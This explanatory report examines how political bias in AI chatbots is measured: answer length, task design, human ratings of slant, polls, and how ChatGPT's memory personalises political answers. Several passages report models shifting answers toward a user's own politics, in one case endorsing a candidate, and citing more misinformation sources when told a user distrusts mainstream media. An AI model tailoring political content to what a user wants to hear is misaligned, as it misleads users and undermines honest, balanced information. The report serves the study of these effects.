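Answer length is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's results. Its model was the most one-sided of six when limited to 30 words and the most neutral of six when it could write several hundred. The critic's experiment also supports this explanation, since removing the Post's instructions cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half without any change to the model. OpenAI has probably trained its models to set out both sides at length, and they do this less when their answers have to be short.

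Results also depend on the task. Anthropic's prompt pairs specify which side to take, and any competent chatbot can follow that instruction in both directions. The Post asked open questions, which leave the choice of arguments to the model. A model can argue well for either side when instructed and still favor one when it chooses the arguments. Grok 4 could therefore score 96 percent for even-handedness while Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning answers to 40 percent of the Post's questions.

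What counts as the political middle depends on the country. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, IssueBench found that every model it tested on American issues was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. With only two parties to compare, even a model slightly left of centre will be closer to the Democrats. In Sweden, the same model can be close to a large party in the middle of the range.

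Finally, the tests define balance differently. The Post counts an answer as balanced if it contains an argument from each side, even if it then recommends the left-leaning policy. OpenAI would count that recommendation as bias. The critic's re-run shows how much the definition matters, because it scored the same answers in several ways. On the questions with a real partisan divide, and with none of the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 16 percent of its answers. When the critic's model graders checked for any preference for the left-leaning side, they found one in 73 percent of the same answers. Most of these preferences were mild, and the graders placed only about one answer in ten solidly on the left. The same change in scoring raised the share for Claude Opus 4.8 from zero to 30 percent.

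## What users see and how they judge it

Most of the tests so far used a scoring rule or a model grader to decide whether an answer leaned left or right. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, asked ordinary Americans to judge instead.

### Ten thousand people rate the answers

In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. People compared answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). A model's score is an average of those judgements. The Washington Post reused the questions in its 2026 test.

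Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One of the 30 questions was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. Democrats have little reason to imagine a left slant, so Republican suspicion can't explain the whole result.

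People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by Musk's xAI's, and the least in Google's. Harrison puts OpenAI's slant at four times Google's, but that ratio means little because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. According to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, people saw no slant in Gemini's answers on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

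When the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning model, as Hall recounts in *AI’s Political Architecture*. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. The answers were anonymous, which helps because raters who knew which ones were Grok's might have expected them to lean right. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

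### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. These answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. A Google model's answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided. People found the neutral answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. The perceived left slant fell most among Republicans.

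The instruction changed the answers without any retraining, so at least part of the slant people noticed was a default that one instruction could weaken, wherever it came from. But the ratings don't show how much the content changed. Words such as "complex" may make an answer sound balanced even if its arguments still favour one side. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence about complexity to a one-sided answer and asking people to rate it again.

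Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Republicans and Democrats each liked answers that leaned their own way more than the other group did, but neither preferred them to neutral ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person who agrees with an answer may call it both good and unslanted. The experiment with the neutral instruction partly avoids this problem, since the researchers changed the answers themselves.

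### What perceived slant measures

Perceived slant is the distance between an answer and what the reader considers the middle, so it depends on who is reading. In a made-up example, Democrats rate a model's answers at −0.1 on average and Republicans rate the same answers at −0.5, where negative numbers mean left-leaning. If the raters are evenly split between the parties, the average is −0.3. If there are three Republicans for every Democrat, the same answers average −0.4.

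Judging answers by perceived slant can count against a true answer if some readers associate it with one party. Defining neutrality as approval has the same problem.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their result, because most of their questions are about values and people from both parties saw a slant. Their argument is convincing for the death penalty, but less so for transgender rights or birthright citizenship, where values are mixed with medical or legal evidence. Hall told Harrison that they plan to test questions where the facts are clear, and that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" may itself strike people as biased.

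An answer can also seem neutral but be wrong. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide. The answer favours neither American party, so raters looking only for a partisan slant might have rated it neutral. Google quickly fixed the problem.

Whether people think a chatbot is biased affects how much they learn from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. People who had received a short message saying that the model was biased against their side were less persuaded by the conversation. A politician who calls chatbots partisan could therefore make even accurate corrections from them less effective.

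### What pollsters have asked

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to judge particular answers, whereas a poll measures a general impression, which may come from using a chatbot, from the news or from a politician's speech.

In the most relevant recent poll, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 2,585 people answered questions between 1 and 4 June 2026, including one on how much they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Among voters, 57 percent chose "not very much" (29 percent) or "not at all" (28 percent).

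The question combined accuracy with bias, so the result doesn't mean that 57 percent think AI is politically biased. Someone who had seen a chatbot invent a candidate could give the same answer as someone who thought it was woke, or someone who thought Musk had made it lean right.

Many people who distrust AI on politics may never have asked it a political question. Estimates of how many Americans have used AI for election information range from 8 percent, in a Pew survey, to 40 percent, in one connected with the Carter Center. Hall and colleagues estimate that one in five ask ChatGPT about politics. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so.

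The clearest party difference in recent polls is in opinions of AI in general. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that 44 percent of Republicans in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of companies' reputations, said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Two years earlier, the two parties had viewed AI companies similarly. The higher Republican figure is surprising if most Republicans believe that chatbots work against them. But they may be responding to the Trump administration's support for the industry rather than to chatbots' answers.

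Few polls ask which way people think AI leans. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how much they have heard or read about AI, and the share answering "a lot" rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. There seems to be no similar series on whether people think chatbots lean left or right, and no major poll on what they think causes a lean. So the share of the public who believe that training text decides an AI's politics is unknown.

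Entrepreneur reports that Meta said, when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, that leading models had "historically leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics" because of their training data. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall take no position on the cause. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said they were studying how users perceive the models, not what motivates the companies. A pollster could ask people who see a lean whether they attribute it to training text, the people who rate answers, the developer's instructions or deliberate intent.

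### The same question from two users

The raters in the 2025 study compared answers from the same set. In everyday use, two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can get different answers because its memory feature adds information kept from each user's earlier conversations to the model's input. Memory doesn't change the model itself, so any difference it makes comes from the input, not from training.

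Users write few of these memories themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou (2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked. Just over half contained psychological insights about the user. A person could therefore reveal much about their politics to ChatGPT without naming a party.

Language models adapted to a user's politics before memory features were common. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation and then asked it factual questions about public figures and organisations. Its answers varied with the affiliation.

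Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how a single memory about the user affects the sources a model cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 midterm elections in 3,000 trials. Hagar gave every model the same search results and changed only the memory. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, made the cited sources more right-leaning. The memory about distrust also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though this varied a lot between models.

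These differences must come from the memories, because nothing else changed. But Hagar's memories were short and explicit, while a real user's may be mostly about recipes and work emails. Researchers had to use real accounts to find out how much real memories matter.

### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterms.

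Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record (such as how tariffs had affected the country) or local election news. Others were direct requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

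The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so with only one answer per setting, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of memory.

Two model graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each grader saw all four answers together in random order, without being told which ones had used memory. If P is the score of an answer with memory and T₁ and T₂ are the scores of the two without, the effect of memory is

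extra gap = average |P − T| − average |T₁ − T₂|

where the first average covers every pairing of an answer with memory and one without. Suppose the two answers without memory score −0.5 and 0, and the two with memory score 0.5 and 1. The four gaps between the settings are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. The gap between the two answers without memory is 0.5, so the extra gap is 0.5.

The real extra gap was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Memory made the most difference for questions about the news.

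The answers also moved towards the user's own side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or about 0.08 points if 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points. The average would be the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the others didn't move at all.

The researchers' two published examples are far more dramatic. A Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy got an answer that the graders scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, memory moved the score from −1.5 to 0. The researchers say that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but the Ohio answer became more neutral as it moved towards the Republican's side. The extra gap shows that memory changes the slant of answers, not that memory makes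 them more slanted.

The graders found only two open endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about one time in four even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come from what an answer emphasises. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

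This fits less well with the large effects on sources that Hagar found, most likely because Hagar put a memory as blunt as "distrusts mainstream media" directly in the model's input, and few real users have one like that.

### How far to trust the audit

The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The finding about the user's own side is less certain than the other, because it is significant only at the 0.05 level. The sample was also small and unusual, since most people would probably hesitate to install an extension that sends questions through their ChatGPT account.

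Both graders were language models. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, although that finding is from 2025 and newer models may do better. The graders may also have been able to guess which answers used memory. If an answer mentioned the user's farm or union job, a grader could have inferred the user's politics and rated the answer accordingly, which would exaggerate the effect.

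Other features of the audit could make the effect look smaller than it is. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, approximate location and some usage data, so the audit did not compare personalised answers with fully anonymous ones. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and the parts they hid may have been the most personal.

The audit also does not show why the answers changed. They may have shifted towards what users wanted to hear, towards topics relevant to them, or both. For a user who has often asked about a parent's medical bills, an answer that focuses on health care is useful, but it could still favour whichever candidate has made health care a priority.

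### How much of a lean comes from the person asking?

Training text can't fully explain the answers users get, because personalisation also changes them. The Democrat in Michigan got two very different answers from ChatGPT depending on whether memory was on, and a change in training text can't have caused that. Training still matters because it shapes how a model uses information about a user, but it may teach the model to adapt to each user rather than take a fixed position.

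The audit supports this only to a small extent. An average shift of 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3 leaves most of an answer's slant unexplained. Memory explains even less of the general left lean that researchers have found, because most of them tested models with no memory of a user. The shifts also largely cancel out across many users. If 60 percent of users were Democrats and 40 percent were Republicans, and answers moved 0.08 points towards each user's side, the average answer would move left by less than 0.02 points.

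A user who has told a chatbot a lot about their politics may get an answer far from its default, as Global Witness found when its invented climate sceptic talked to Grok. When someone posts a screenshot of ChatGPT taking a political side, other people can't see what it had stored about that user. They would need to ask the same question several times with memory off before treating the answer as ChatGPT's usual one.
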